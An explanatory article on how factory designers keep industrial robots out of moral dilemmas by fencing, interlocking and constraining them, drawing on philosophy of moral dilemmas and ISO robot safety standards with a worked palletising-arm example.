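# Avoiding moral dilemmas in industrial robots by regulating the environment and constraining action

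## What is a moral dilemma, and how could a factory robot face one?

Industrial robots are programmable mechanical arms that weld, paint, assemble and stack goods in factories and warehouses. Many are strong and fast enough to kill a person, and people work near them every day. Allen, Wallach and Smit noted in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) that such robots had already caused injuries and deaths while only repeating mechanical tasks. The ordinary industrial robot has no representation of right and wrong. Instead, its designers and the firms that install it arrange the workplace and limit the robot's movements so that it should always have an action available that breaks no rule, most often stopping.

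The approach matters to machine ethics, the branch of AI research that tries to make autonomous systems respect ethical, legal and social norms. It offers an alternative to building machines that reason about ethics, because a machine that never faces a moral dilemma does not need to solve one. Whether engineers can arrange that depends on what a dilemma is and what kind of thing a robot arm is.

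### Conflicts, dilemmas and missing facts

Philosophers use the word "dilemma" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, where it means any hard choice. On the standard account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* entry, an agent faces a moral dilemma when morality requires them to do each of two things, they can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Whatever the agent does, they will fail to do something they ought to do.

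The condition that neither obligation overrides the other rules out many everyday conflicts. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. The man ought to return the weapon and he ought to protect people from harm, but at that moment he cannot do both. Protecting people plainly matters more, so this conflict is not a dilemma, and the man can return the weapon once his friend has recovered.

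Uncertainty can also look like a dilemma. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who wanted to join the fight against the Germans but whose mother lived with him and had no other consolation. Some philosophers think the student only lacks information. If he knew he would make a real difference to the war, he should fight, and if he knew he would make none, he should stay with his mother. Others think the two duties weigh the same and that no further facts would help him. Philosophers call a conflict epistemic when one requirement prevails but the agent cannot tell which, and ontological when neither prevails. Only an ontological conflict is a genuine dilemma. For a machine, a better sensor might settle an epistemic conflict that comes from missing facts, but it would not help with an ontological one.

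In the hardest cases, the conflict comes from a single rule. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. Ranking moral rules by importance does not help her, because only one rule is involved. Philosophers also call her case a prohibition dilemma, because every feasible action is forbidden. Sartre's student, if he faces a dilemma at all, faces an obligation dilemma, in which more than one action is obligatory. The dilemmas people imagine for factory robots are generally like Sophie's, in that the robot will hurt somebody whatever it does next.

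Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory would leave no room for genuine dilemmas, and a short argument supports them. In a dilemma, an agent ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both. Many ethicists accept that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that "ought" implies "can". Together, these principles imply that the agent can do both A and B, which contradicts the description of the dilemma. Anyone who believes in dilemmas therefore has to give up one of the principles. Those who keep both usually say that Sophie's duty is to save one child *or* the other, much as a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers does no wrong by saving either.

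Robot designers don't need to settle this disagreement, because a situation in which every option injures someone is worth preventing in a factory however it is described.

### Ethics built in, and ethics reasoned out

In all of these examples, the person facing the dilemma understands what is at stake. A robot arm does not, so it is fair to ask in what sense it could face one.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by their relation to ethics. The weakest kind, the ethical impact agent, is anything whose actions do good or harm, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent is designed with ethical considerations in mind, usually safety or security. Moor's examples are the cash machine, which must pay out the right sum and often caps the daily withdrawal, and the aircraft device that warns pilots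 when they are close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information about many kinds of situation, work out what ought to happen, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act, are explicit ethical agents. Moor reserved the term "full ethical agent" for beings with consciousness, intentionality and free will. His main example is the normal adult human.

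Only the contrast between implicit and explicit agents matters much for industrial robots. Moor (2007) described it in an earlier version of the argument, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*. Implicit agents perform automatic ethical actions in fixed situations, while explicit agents have, or behave as if they had, general principles that they apply to each case. Moor allowed that the difference may sometimes be one of degree, and also thought that a field which aimed only at implicit agents would be "content with too little", a view that the makers of factory robots in effect do not share.

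*On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) builds on Moor's account and gives a sharper test: a machine meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it. Designers typically ensure this by removing unethical actions from the set the machine can choose from. Showing that such a machine complies means showing that there are certain things it cannot do. If it does one of them anyway, it is defective rather than immoral, like a toaster that electrocutes its owner.

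Dyrkolbotn and colleagues prefer to classify machines by what an outside observer could guarantee about their behavior, because Moor's categories depend on how a machine reasons internally, which is hard to inspect in complex systems. For example, a robotic floor cleaner might work in a house with stairs and a toddler. If the manufacturer can list every state of the surroundings and prove that the cleaner won't push the child down the stairs in any of them, the cleaner is an implicit ethical agent, however sophisticated its software. Nobody can give that proof in an open environment, where the most anyone can offer is a theory of how the cleaner will tend to behave.

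Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote a book on the design of moral machines, drew a similar distinction, which Dennis and Slavkovik summarise in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018). A machine has *operational morality* when its designers have settled the moral significance of its actions entirely in advance. It has *functional morality* when it can make moral judgements while choosing an action, without direct human instructions. Dennis and Slavkovik match operational morality to Moor's implicit agents and functional morality to his explicit ones. Operational morality is continuous with ordinary safety engineering. A designer who decides that a machine must halt when a door opens has made a moral decision, whether or not anyone involved would call it one.

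People are still responsible for the decision. In Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach observes that the values in such systems are largely those of the engineers who build them or the companies that employ those engineers. He adds that for simple applications, the engineers can anticipate every situation that will come up. An article in Yale Scientific reports Wallach's view that the moral significance of what today's machines do lies with the people involved in their design and use. Those people include the employer who runs the machine and the worker who props open its gate.

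A factory robot could face a dilemma if every movement available to it would break a rule its makers meant it to keep. Because its morality is operational, it cannot be torn between duties as Sartre's student was. The people who designed, installed and started the robot are responsible for the dilemma.

### The industrial robot and its workplace

Engineers know fairly precisely where such a robot works and who may be near it. The main international reference is the International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), especially its second part, ISO 10218-2:2025, which covers the installation of robots in workplaces. The 2025 text replaced a 2011 edition.

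ISO defines an *industrial robot* as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", programmable in three or more axes, fixed in place or to a mobile platform, for use in automation in an industrial environment. The robot includes the arm, the controller and the means of programming it. An *industrial environment* is a workplace that the public may not freely enter, or where nobody would reasonably expect the public to be while the robot performs its tasks. Examples include factories, laboratories, pharmaceutical plants and warehouses.

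Under the two definitions together, whether a robot counts as industrial depends partly on where it works. A factory arm would fall outside the standard if it mixed drinks in a hotel lobby, because ISO excludes service robots that the public can access.

ISO also defines larger units that include the robot. A *robot system* is the robot plus its gripper or other tool, with its sensors. A *robot application* adds the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. A *robot cell*, as Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* describes it, is a robot application with safeguards in place to protect people. The 2025 edition emphasizes the application because the danger so often lies there. In ISO's example, a small payload such as a hot metal bolt can be harmful, while a large box of paper tissues is not.

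In the standard, ISO also assumes that only operators have access and that all operators are working adults. The standard does not cover places where the public or non-working adults can get in, and it excludes medical care, household products, military uses and the lifting or transport of people. It does cover misuse that the integrator, the firm that assembles the installation, could reasonably foresee, which presumably includes a worker leaning in to save a few seconds. It does not cover a child who wanders in from the street or a confused patient. The designers of an industrial robot therefore start with a population that an employer can select and instruct, which already greatly restricts what can happen.

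### Two situations at a palletising arm

Stacking goods on pallets is among the oldest and simplest jobs for industrial robots. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* lists it with welding and painting among the familiar uses (KAN is the German commission that deals with occupational safety in standards). Suppose a robot arm at the end of a conveyor picks up 5 kg boxes one at a time and stacks them in layers on a pallet. A fence with one gate surrounds the arm. Now and then a box arrives crooked and jams, and an operator goes in to clear it.

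Suppose first that the operator opens the gate while the arm is in mid-swing with a box in its gripper. The employer's wish to have the pallet finished, perhaps for a waiting lorry, is a reason to carry on, but the arm might hit the operator, which is a reason to stop. This is not a dilemma, because the obligation not to hit the operator overrides the obligation to finish the pallet. The box can be stacked two minutes later, just as Socrates' friend can have his weapon back later. The robot doesn't have to weigh these reasons, since a switch on the gate can stop the arm whenever the gate opens, whatever the cause.

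In a different version of this case, the gate switch has failed and two operators have gone in together. The arm has come down with a box and pinned one operator's forearm against the half-built stack. The arm can back away only through the spot where the other operator is crouching beside the conveyor with no room to get clear. If the arm presses on, it crushes the forearm. If it backs off, it strikes the crouching operator. If it holds its position, the pressure keeps damaging the forearm.

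This looks like a dilemma of prohibition, like Sophie's. The rule against injuring people forbids each movement and also forbids standing still. The controller could carry out any one of the three commands, but none satisfies the rule for both people. Ranking rules can't resolve the conflict, because only one rule is involved.

This may still not be a genuine dilemma. If the trapped arm will only bruise, while the backward swing would hit the other operator on the head, then holding still clearly does less harm and one requirement overrides the other. If the harms are unequal but the controller has no sensor that could detect this, the problem is missing information. The case remains a candidate for a genuine dilemma only if the injuries are comparable and all the facts are known. Even then, a philosopher who rejects dilemmas would say that the duty is simply to spare one operator or the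 other. Allen and colleagues asked what a machine should do when all the options it can identify might harm people, and whether it should hand the decision to a human controller. They also asked whether a machine that did so would be autonomous enough, but this hardly matters for a palletising arm, which is not bought for its autonomy.

Industrial practice tries to keep the arm from having to choose between the two operators, rather than equip it to make that choice. It does so in two ways, which Fisher, List and colleagues identify in *Engineering Moral Machines* as the traditional means of keeping machines of limited autonomy safe. People can use a machine only in a strictly controlled environment, as they do with automated trains and factory arms, or they can build it with very little power to affect its surroundings, as they do with robotic floor cleaners. Fisher and colleagues present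 these as alternatives, but a robot cell can combine them.

Regulating the surroundings means deciding what the robot can encounter. Dennis and Slavkovik describe industrial robots as working in a segregated space that only trained staff may enter. For the palletising arm, regulating the surroundings includes the fence and gate, with their guards and stops. It also includes simpler measures, such as a rule that only one person enters at a time, or a conveyor placed so that the usual jam happens well away from the stack.

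Restricting the robot's actions limits how it can respond to whatever it encounters. The integrator can cap the arm's speed, cut off part of its reach, or limit the force with which it can press, so that a person's forearm caught against the boxes would be hurt but not broken. These limits are what Allen and colleagues call hard constraints, which a machine must never violate, as opposed to soft constraints, which it may relax to pursue other goals. For example, a speed cap that applies while the gate is open holds however long the backlog of boxes grows. If the robot were only penalized for exceeding the cap, a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty.

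With both parts in place, the arm should always have at least one permitted action, and its controller need never represent what an operator is or why injuring one would be wrong. Allen and colleagues use the term "bounded morality" for what a well-chosen set of constraints can give a machine. It holds as long as the machine faces only situations that its designers' constraints allow for.

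## Why would changing the environment remove a dilemma?

A moral dilemma depends on circumstances as well as rules. Sophie's duty to protect her children conflicted with itself only when a camp guard forced her to choose between them. If circumstances can make sound rules conflict, then different circumstances can prevent the conflict, and engineers have unusual control over a factory robot's circumstances.

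### Consistent rules in bad circumstances

The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus developed this idea in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). She argued that a moral code can generate dilemmas without contradicting itself, in response to some philosophers' fear that it could not. Her definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that rules are consistent if there is at least one possible world where people could follow all of them in every situation that arose. A rule to keep a gate open at all times and a rule to keep it shut at all times are inconsistent because no such world exists. A defence lawyer's duties to keep her client's disclosures secret and to tell the court if her client lies under oath are consistent. They conflict whenever a client commits perjury, but in a world where no client did so, lawyers could always follow both.

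Knowing that a better world is possible does not tell a lawyer whose client has just lied what to do in this one. But if the conflict comes from the circumstances rather than the moral code, people have a reason to change the circumstances. Marcus therefore proposed a second-order duty, a duty about one's other duties. People should arrange their lives and institutions to minimize moral conflict, so that whenever they ought to do X and ought to do Y, they can do both. Someone who avoids making two promises for the same evening is following this advice. Marcus meant the duty as an aim, so it applies even to people who cannot fully achieve it.

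*Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) describes an approach called "regulation", in which the environment makes it impossible for a machine to deviate from the rules, so it never gets into a dilemma and has no moral decision to make. Dignum's example is the smart highway, where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles. Regulation is one of four ways the paper lists to settle what an autonomous system does when a moral decision comes up. In the other three, people keep control of the decision, the machine reasons about ethics, or it chooses at random. An integrator can do much to regulate a robot cell's environment, because it is only a few square metres with a fence around it.

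### Moral overload

Better equipment can also remove a conflict. In *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (reprinted in PDH Academy's *Florida Engineers Laws and Rules Course 2013 to 2015*, 2014), the Delft philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel apply Marcus's duty to technology. They take the term "moral overload" from Timur Kuran, who used it for situations in which people cannot live by all their values at once.

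Kuran's definition starts with the *opportunity set*, X, which contains every option that is physically and practically possible. Each of the agent's values sets a threshold and excludes the options that fall short of it. The options that meet every threshold form the *moral opportunity set*, Xm. If Xm is empty, the agent is overloaded and will violate one of her values whatever she chooses.

In an example with invented numbers, a two-jaw gripper must hold a 5 kg box without letting it slip. It also must not injure a finger caught between jaw and box, which its designers take to mean pressing with no more than 50 newtons. Friction holds the box up. The box weighs about 49 newtons and the two jaws share the load, so each must press with at least 49/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction between jaw and cardboard. For smooth steel jaws with a μ of 0.3, that minimum is about 82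 newtons. No force meets both demands, so Xm is empty. Rubber pads that raise μ to 0.8 lower the minimum to about 31 newtons. Any force between 31 and 50 newtons then meets both demands, so nobody has to decide whether dropping the box is worse than crushing a finger.

Van den Hoven and colleagues think people tend to forget about solutions like this. People usually respond to a dilemma by weighing the values and trading one off against another. Even a justified trade-off leaves what philosophers call a moral residue, which is an unfulfilled duty and the guilt or regret it causes. Kuran described how people also make up for a failure later, explain the conflict away, avoid situations in which they would have to choose, or revise their values. Van den Hoven and colleagues add innovation, which enlarges the set of available options. In their example, your new neighbors invite you to a house-warming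 party and you feel obliged to go, but you have to look after your baby and have no babysitter. A baby monitor lets you do both, which the technology of ancient Greece would not have allowed.

A robot cell relies on both avoidance and innovation. The fence prevents situations in which the arm might hit somebody, and a better gripper gives the arm a good option in situations that still arise. Van den Hoven and colleagues warn that people can neglect their responsibilities by avoiding dilemmas. That criticism seems fair when an official avoids a hard decision, but not when a company keeps people away from a moving arm.

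*Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* points out that innovation can resolve a value conflict only if the conflict comes from what is technically possible at present, and not from the values themselves. The conflict over the jaws was technical, since it came from slippery steel. No device would help if the factory's owner wanted nobody ever to enter the cell and also wanted a person inside it to inspect every box.

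The easiest way to fill an empty moral opportunity set is to relax the rules. The gripper's designers could have kept the steel jaws and raised the limit for fingers to 90 newtons. Sven Ove Hansson, whom van den Hoven and colleagues quote, objects that avoiding dilemmas by changing a moral code always makes the code less demanding. A code exists to give other people's interests enough weight, and he thinks that loosening it to spare the agent discomfort is "tantamount to an abdication of morality". The rules for a robot cell should therefore be settled on grounds other than avoiding dilemmas, and the cell should then be engineered so that it can meet all of them at once.

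### From successful machines to acceptable ones

Roboticists call the setting in which a robot operates its *envelope*, a term that originally meant only the three-dimensional space the robot can reach. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) use "working envelope" for the segregated space around a robot, and predict that driverless cars will not stay inside one.

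The philosopher Luciano Floridi gave the word a broader meaning. Robbins (2019) explains in *AI and the path to envelopment* that, for Floridi, robots succeed when people build small environments around them that suit their limited abilities. Floridi's example is the dishwasher, a closed box in which water, heat and racks do the job well and which needs no concept of a dish. A humanoid robot washing dishes at a kitchen sink would do the job badly.

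Floridi's envelopes describe when machines will succeed, and Robbins uses the same example to argue that they also describe when machines are morally acceptable. The dishwasher has none of the problems that the humanoid would have. The humanoid would keep meeting new situations that call for judgment, and its misjudgments could do harm. It might scrub a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. It would also share a room with people, and its task would be vague, since "wash the dishes" might or might not include sweeping up a broken glass.

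Robbins says people must know five things about a machine to build an envelope for it, but they don't need to know how it reaches its decisions. The table applies his list to the palletising arm.

| What people must know | What it means | The palletising arm |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which a learning system learned | None, if engineers programmed every movement |
| Inputs | The combined data from all its sensors | Signals from the conveyor, the gripper and the gate switch |
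| Function | What the machine is for | Moving boxes from conveyor to pallet |
| Outputs | Everything it is able to do | Every position, speed and grip the hardware allows |
| Boundaries | The situations it can encounter | Those that can occur inside the fence |

A machine's function can differ greatly from its outputs. A driverless car's function is to get from one place to another, but its outputs include every swerve and hard brake. Similarly, the palletising arm's outputs include hitting someone on the head, although its function sounds harmless.

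These properties also compensate for one another. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only output legal moves, so Robbins says it would not matter if it received live video from cameras all over the world. A machine that fires bullets might be acceptable if it fired only on a user's command inside a bulletproof room. A strong robot arm is more like the gun than the Go program, so its acceptability depends mainly on its boundaries. Where the necessary envelope is too difficult or costly to build, Robbins concludes that using the machine would be unethical. He applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2019. General-purpose AI is a deeper problem for his account because it has no precise function. He also accepts that an envelope can itself be objectionable, and repeats Floridi's worry that people may adapt to machines.

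### The argument and its condition

With these pieces in place, the case for regulating the environment and constraining the robot's actions can be set out in four premises.

1. A robot faces a dilemma only in a state in which every action available to it breaks a rule.
2. The layout of the workplace and the design of the robot affect which states can occur and which actions are available in them.
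3. Designers can use this influence to confine the robot to states in which at least one action is permitted.
4. The robot takes only permitted actions.

It follows that the robot never faces a dilemma and never has to weigh one rule against another.

Symbols make the third premise more exact. Let *s* be a state of the cell: where the arm is, how fast it is moving, what it is holding, where people are, and which devices are working. Let A(*s*) be the set of actions available to the robot in that state. Each rule excludes some of them, and the permitted set P(*s*) contains those that no rule excludes. The designers have to ensure that

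P(*s*) ≠ ∅ for every reachable state *s*.

The robot must have at least one permitted action in every state that can arise while it follows its rules, whatever the people around it do. The set of permitted actions, P(*s*), is essentially Kuran's moral opportunity set with rules in place of values, and the designers have to check that it isn't empty in any of these states.

The word "reachable" makes the condition stricter than it first appears, because an action can break no rule now and still lead to a state in which every action breaks one. In the two-operator case, P(*s*) was empty once the arm had pinned the first operator's forearm, but a moment earlier the arm could have stopped without hurting anyone. The designers therefore have to forbid any movement after which it would be too late to stop safely. They also have to work backwards, forbidding any earlier action that could leave the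 robot with no alternative to such a movement. Some control methods do this backward step automatically.

The condition also rules out conflicts in which one rule overrides another. Philosophers don't call these dilemmas, but P(*s*) is still empty, and the robot would need a ranking of the rules to choose an action. To keep P(*s*) non-empty, designers have to be careful about what they count as a rule. If "keep stacking until the pallet is full" were a rule alongside "stop when the gate opens", P(*s*) would be empty whenever an operator opened the gate mid-task. Designers instead make filling the pallet a goal, which the arm pursues only through permitted actions.

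### A gripper that drops its load

Suppose the palletising arm's jaws need electricity to stay closed, and the emergency stop cuts power to the whole machine. An operator is crouching by the stack to clear a jam, and the arm has halted above her with a box in its jaws. A colleague sees smoke coming from the controller and presses the emergency stop.

One rule requires the machine to cut the power whenever somebody presses the emergency stop, and another forbids it to drop a load on a person. If it cuts the power, the jaws open and the box falls on the operator. If it keeps the power on, it disobeys the emergency stop, which may have been pressed because the controller is on fire. Those are the only two actions available, so no action is permitted (P(*s*) = ∅).

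Suppose the integrator had fitted jaws that a spring holds shut and a motor opens. When the power goes off, the spring keeps hold of the box. Cutting the power now satisfies both rules, and P(*s*) contains only that action. The rules are just as strict and the operator is still crouching under the box, but cutting the power no longer drops it. In Marcus's terms, the two rules were consistent all along because a machine could obey both in some possible world, and the integrator has made that world actual by changing the jaws.

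The emergency stop and the jaws of the original machine each worked as they should, but combining them created a conflict. Robbins discusses a similar problem with driverless cars, which contain many separate algorithms. He concludes that people should know the inputs, outputs, function and boundaries of each component but evaluate the car as a whole, because its turns and braking are what people experience. A robot cell likewise needs assessing as a whole.

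The colleague who presses the button also faces a conflict created by whoever chose the gripper's jaws. Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021), in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, argue that moral conflicts often result from bad decisions in the recent past. For instance, governments that had cut their healthcare budgets made dilemmas more likely once the pandemic arrived. They also call the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram from five people towards one, a poor engineering model for real decisions, partly because framing a choice this way can misrepresent the options. An engineer who is asked whether the machine should drop the box or ignore the button should probably question the choice of gripper.

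Changing the layout would also work. If the arm's route never passed over a place where somebody could stand, the robot could never reach the state with a person under the box, so it would not matter that no action was permitted in that state.

However, a spring that keeps the jaws shut without power will also keep them shut on a trapped hand. Van den Hoven and colleagues warn that new technical options bring new risks and can create new moral overload. Their example is nuclear power, which can reduce greenhouse gas emissions but leaves waste that people must store for thousands of years. After each fix, the designers have to check the condition again, including for cases where stopping the robot injures someone.

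### Prohibitions and duties to help

Many of these solutions depend on the arm being able to stand still. Standing still is useful because an industrial robot's rules are almost all prohibitions, which only remove certain actions from A(*s*). Designers can forbid striking people, crushing them, burning them and throwing things at them, and standing still will usually still be allowed, because an arm at rest usually does none of those things.

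A duty to help rules out every action that doesn't help, usually including standing still. Suppose a stack of boxes collapses and traps two operators, who both urgently need someone to lift the boxes off them. An arm whose only duty is to avoid hurting people can stay where it is. If it also had a duty to rescue anyone in urgent need, but could rescue only one person at a time, its duty to each operator would rule out every action except rescuing that operator, so P(*s*) would be empty.

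Dignum gives two real types of machine with this problem: search-and-rescue robots that must prioritise victims, and medicine dispensers that must choose between two patients when there is not enough for both. These machines exist to help people, so doing nothing counts as a failure. Marcus's remedy still applies in principle, since a larger stock would let the dispenser serve both patients. But nobody can guarantee that the stock will always be large enough, or regulate a collapsed building in advance.

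Factory designers avoid the difficulty by giving the robot no duty to help. That duty falls to the people nearby, such as the shift supervisor or the first-aider, and the cell has to be built so that they can get in quickly. This arrangement is reasonable when the robot stacks boxes and people are on hand. It would not suit a machine that works alone with someone who depends on it.

### How secure are the premises?

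The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument fails only if a premise is false. The premise most open to doubt is that designers can confine the robot to good states. Charisi and colleagues note that an algorithm for ethical decisions has to specify every scenario in which such a decision could come up. A cell with only 20 two-position switches and sensors has 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of readings, not counting the positions of the arm or the people. An engineer cannot inspect these one by one, and a dangerous combination may involve something that no sensor measures.

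Designers can avoid much of this by finding one action that is permitted across a large class of states. If halting is harmless whenever the gate is open and the arm is clear of people, designers need to show only that the gate switch works and that halting is harmless in those conditions, whatever the readings of the other 19 devices. This covers many situations that nobody has imagined, but not all of them. A second person behind the arm, or a box hanging over someone's head, can make halting harmful.

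The robot may also fail to keep to its rules. If a gate switch sticks in the closed position, the arm can keep moving after someone has opened the gate and walked in. The best response is to include such faults in the states, so that the designers must also find a permitted action for "the gate is open and its switch has failed". They still have to decide which faults are likely enough to include.

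A separate problem is that a robot can satisfy the condition and still behave badly. If it has no rules, every available action is permitted, so P(*s*) is never empty as long as the robot can do something. A robot whose only rule is "do not damage the conveyor" would also pass, even if it kept injuring operators. Marcus's test shows that rules are consistent, not that they are good. Robbins makes a parallel point about envelopes. People could know everything on his list about a machine whose function is to create a superbug, and they still should not build it.

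Even if the rules are good, someone had to weigh competing interests to write them. The limit of 50 newtons for a trapped finger, for example, is a compromise between the operator's comfort and the machine's usefulness. The robot can avoid weighing these interests only because a designer has already done so. Van den Hoven and colleagues argue that engineers have a "meta-task responsibility" to see to it that other people can do what they ought to do.

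The strategy is still useful because it lets a designer make the decision in advance. The designer has weeks to think, can consult the operators, and can write down reasons for others to challenge, whereas the controller of a moving arm has a fraction of a second and cannot distinguish a bruise from a fracture. However, the designer must decide for a whole class of cases without seeing any of them, and may choose a limit that turns out to be wrong for a particular person.

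Changing the environment can also solve the wrong problem. Van den Hoven and colleagues discuss the "technological fix", a technical solution to a social problem. They note that world hunger may have more to do with the distribution of food, land and income than with how much food the world can grow. If the palletising arm's operators keep reaching past the guard because their production target leaves no time to stop the machine, a better guard may reduce the injuries without removing the time pressure that causes them.

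### Does removing moral struggle lose anything?

Some people may feel that a world engineered to avoid moral conflict would be poorer. Van den Hoven and colleagues themselves describe moral residue as a motor of innovation, because people who feel guilty about a duty they could not fulfil have a reason to change the situation before it recurs. If engineers removed every conflict, people might lose this reason to innovate.

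Frank (2019), in *What Do We Have to Lose?*, examines a general version of this worry by imagining a "moral Shangri-La" in which drugs, nudges and persuasive devices make good behavior almost effortless. Foods that do a lot of environmental harm sit on the lowest shelves, and a keyboard that detects rising stress interrupts its owner in the middle of a gossipy email. People there would have fewer occasions for self-doubt, and might grow complacent and less willing to experiment morally. Frank considers whether this would hold back moral progress, which she defines as discovering and applying new values or becoming sensitive to new sources of harm. She rejects the idea that moral struggle is valuable because it helps bring about such progress.

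Struggle can also do damage. Frank discusses research on "moral distress", which nurses suffer when they know the right thing to do but something such as hospital policy or a lack of time prevents them from doing it. The distress sometimes leads nurses to speak out about bad practices, but it can also numb them to ethical problems, and studies have linked it to burnout.

The objection is even weaker for industrial robots. A robot arm does not struggle with a conflict, so it loses nothing when the conflict disappears. An operator who no longer has to choose between pressing the emergency stop and protecting a colleague loses an experience few people would want. Whatever she might have learned from it probably would not justify the risk to her colleague.

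Part of the worry still applies. Frank assumes for the sake of argument that the technology gets morality right, and she sets aside the question of whose values its makers build in. Factories cannot assume this, because their limits reflect what particular people knew and cared about when they set them, and people have little reason to review those limits while a cell runs smoothly. The spring-loaded gripper exists only because someone worried about the load falling. A firm can keep people thinking about such risks by recording dropped boxes and near misses and asking the operators about them, without putting anyone in danger.

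## How are factories laid out to keep people and robot hazards apart?

ISO 12100, the general standard for safe machinery, sets a fixed order for protective measures, and ISO 10218 follows the same approach for robots. Designers should first try to make the machine itself safer, for example by using gripper jaws that hold a box without power. The layout of a robot cell depends largely on which hazards remain after that.

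### Design first, then guard, then warn

ISO (2025) sets out the order in which a designer assesses and reduces risk in a draft revision of ISO 12100, which will replace the 2010 edition. DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026) gave 14 September 2026 as the deadline for comments on a draft. The designer first describes what the machine is for, who will be near it, how far it moves and how people might predictably misuse it. She then identifies the hazards and estimates the risk from each, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. If a risk needs reducing, she works through three steps.

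The first step is *inherently safe design*, which removes or reduces a hazard by changing the machine itself. A designer can widen the gap between two moving parts until a person's arm fits through safely, narrow it until a finger can't fit, or make the parts lighter, slower or weaker. Making equipment more reliable also gives people fewer reasons to go near it. Operators enter the palletising cell mainly to clear jams, so a rail that keeps boxes straight on the conveyor might protect them better than anything built around the robot arm. According to ISO, automatic feeding devices help prevent accidents to operators but can create hazards when someone has to correct a fault.

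The next step is *safeguarding*, for hazards that the designer cannot reasonably remove. It uses guards, which are physical barriers, and protective devices, such as light curtains or pressure-sensitive mats, which detect people. It also includes emergency stops and provisions for rescue. The last step is *information for use*, which includes warnings, working procedures, training requirements and advice on protective equipment. ISO does not allow this information to replace the earlier steps.

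The stated reason for this order is that features built into a machine are likely to keep working, but experience shows that safeguards can fail or be defeated and that people may not follow instructions. ISO (2003) gave the same reason in almost the same words in an earlier edition.

There is also a moral case for the order, because each step depends more on the person at risk than the one before. A gap too narrow for a finger protects a tired operator as well as an alert one. A guard protects her as long as people keep it in place and working. A warning protects her only if she reads it, remembers it and acts on it. She probably did not choose the machine or set the pace of work, but she gets hurt if her attention lapses. The designer knows more about the hazard and has more control over it, so it seems fair for the designer to bear more of the burden of preventing injury.

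An operator's own care does not protect her from a colleague who starts the machine while she is inside, and she can still be careful around a safer machine. It therefore makes sense to design around operators' mistakes, even if some might find this condescending to competent adults who can look after themselves.

The order also matters for meeting the previous section's condition that the robot must have a permitted action in every reachable state, whatever the people around it do. Information for use cannot guarantee this, because people can ignore instructions. If a cell relies solely on a rule that only one person may enter at a time, two operators can still end up inside with the arm between them.

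Design has limits too. ISO asks for the greatest practicable reduction in risk, taking into account the machine's safety, its ability to do its job, its usability and its cost, in that order. An arm that stacks 5 kg boxes quickly will probably be strong and fast enough to hurt someone, so the integrator also needs safeguards.

### Around the palletising arm

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, distinguishes several spaces around a robot. The *maximum space* is everything the arm could reach with its tool and load. The *restricted space* is the part the arm can still reach when limiting devices block some of its movement, and the *operating space* is the part the current program uses. The *safeguarded space* is the area the guards and sensors protect.

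Suppose the palletising arm can reach 2.5 metres in every direction, but the conveyor and pallet are in front of it and a walkway runs behind. The integrator can fit stops that prevent the arm from turning towards the walkway. A programming error might still send the arm to the wrong place in front, but the controller never has to check whether the walkway is clear. The restricted space has to include the box in the gripper, and ISO also requires an allowance for dynamic effects such as a swinging load.

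The fence should enclose this whole restricted space, even if the arm normally uses only half of it. OSHA points out that robot programs are often complex and that some movements happen so rarely that people don't expect them. An operator who has watched the arm stack boxes for a month may never have seen it move to its maintenance position.

#### Fence and gate

A fence is a *fixed guard*, which people can open only with tools or by breaking its fastenings. ISO calls for fixed guards wherever operators do not need access during normal work. The robot does not have to tell a person from a pallet, because the fence keeps both out of its path. A fence can also stop a box that the arm throws, if its panels are strong enough and its openings small enough.

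If operators often need to enter a cell, someone will eventually leave a fixed guard off. The palletising cell therefore has a gate with an *interlock*, a device that prevents hazardous movement while the gate is open. If somebody opens the gate while the arm is moving, the interlock triggers a command to bring the arm to a safe state. The controller does not have to weigh the operator's safety against finishing the pallet, or assess her reason for entering.

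A moving arm takes time to stop, so someone who opens the gate might reach it before it comes to rest. The integrator can put the gate farther away or fit *guard locking*, which keeps the gate shut until the danger has passed. ISO also requires that if part of an interlocking guard is missing or fails, the fault must prevent hazardous movement or stop it. Automatic monitoring can achieve this, for example by comparing two switches on the same gate. If one sticks in the closed position, the controller can detect the mismatch and stop the arm.

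#### Light curtain

Finished pallets leave through an opening in the fence, where a gate would slow the work. The integrator can put a *light curtain* there, a row of light beams between two posts. If something interrupts a beam, the arm stops without the robot having to identify what crossed it.

Finished pallets also cross the curtain's beams, so designers can *mute* the curtain, which means automatically suspending its protection for a short time. The system then has to distinguish a pallet from a person, which brings back a little of the decision the curtain was meant to avoid. The designer decides in advance which signals count as a pallet, perhaps a particular sequence from sensors along the conveyor. A person who produced the same sequence, for instance by riding out on a pallet, could pass through undetected.

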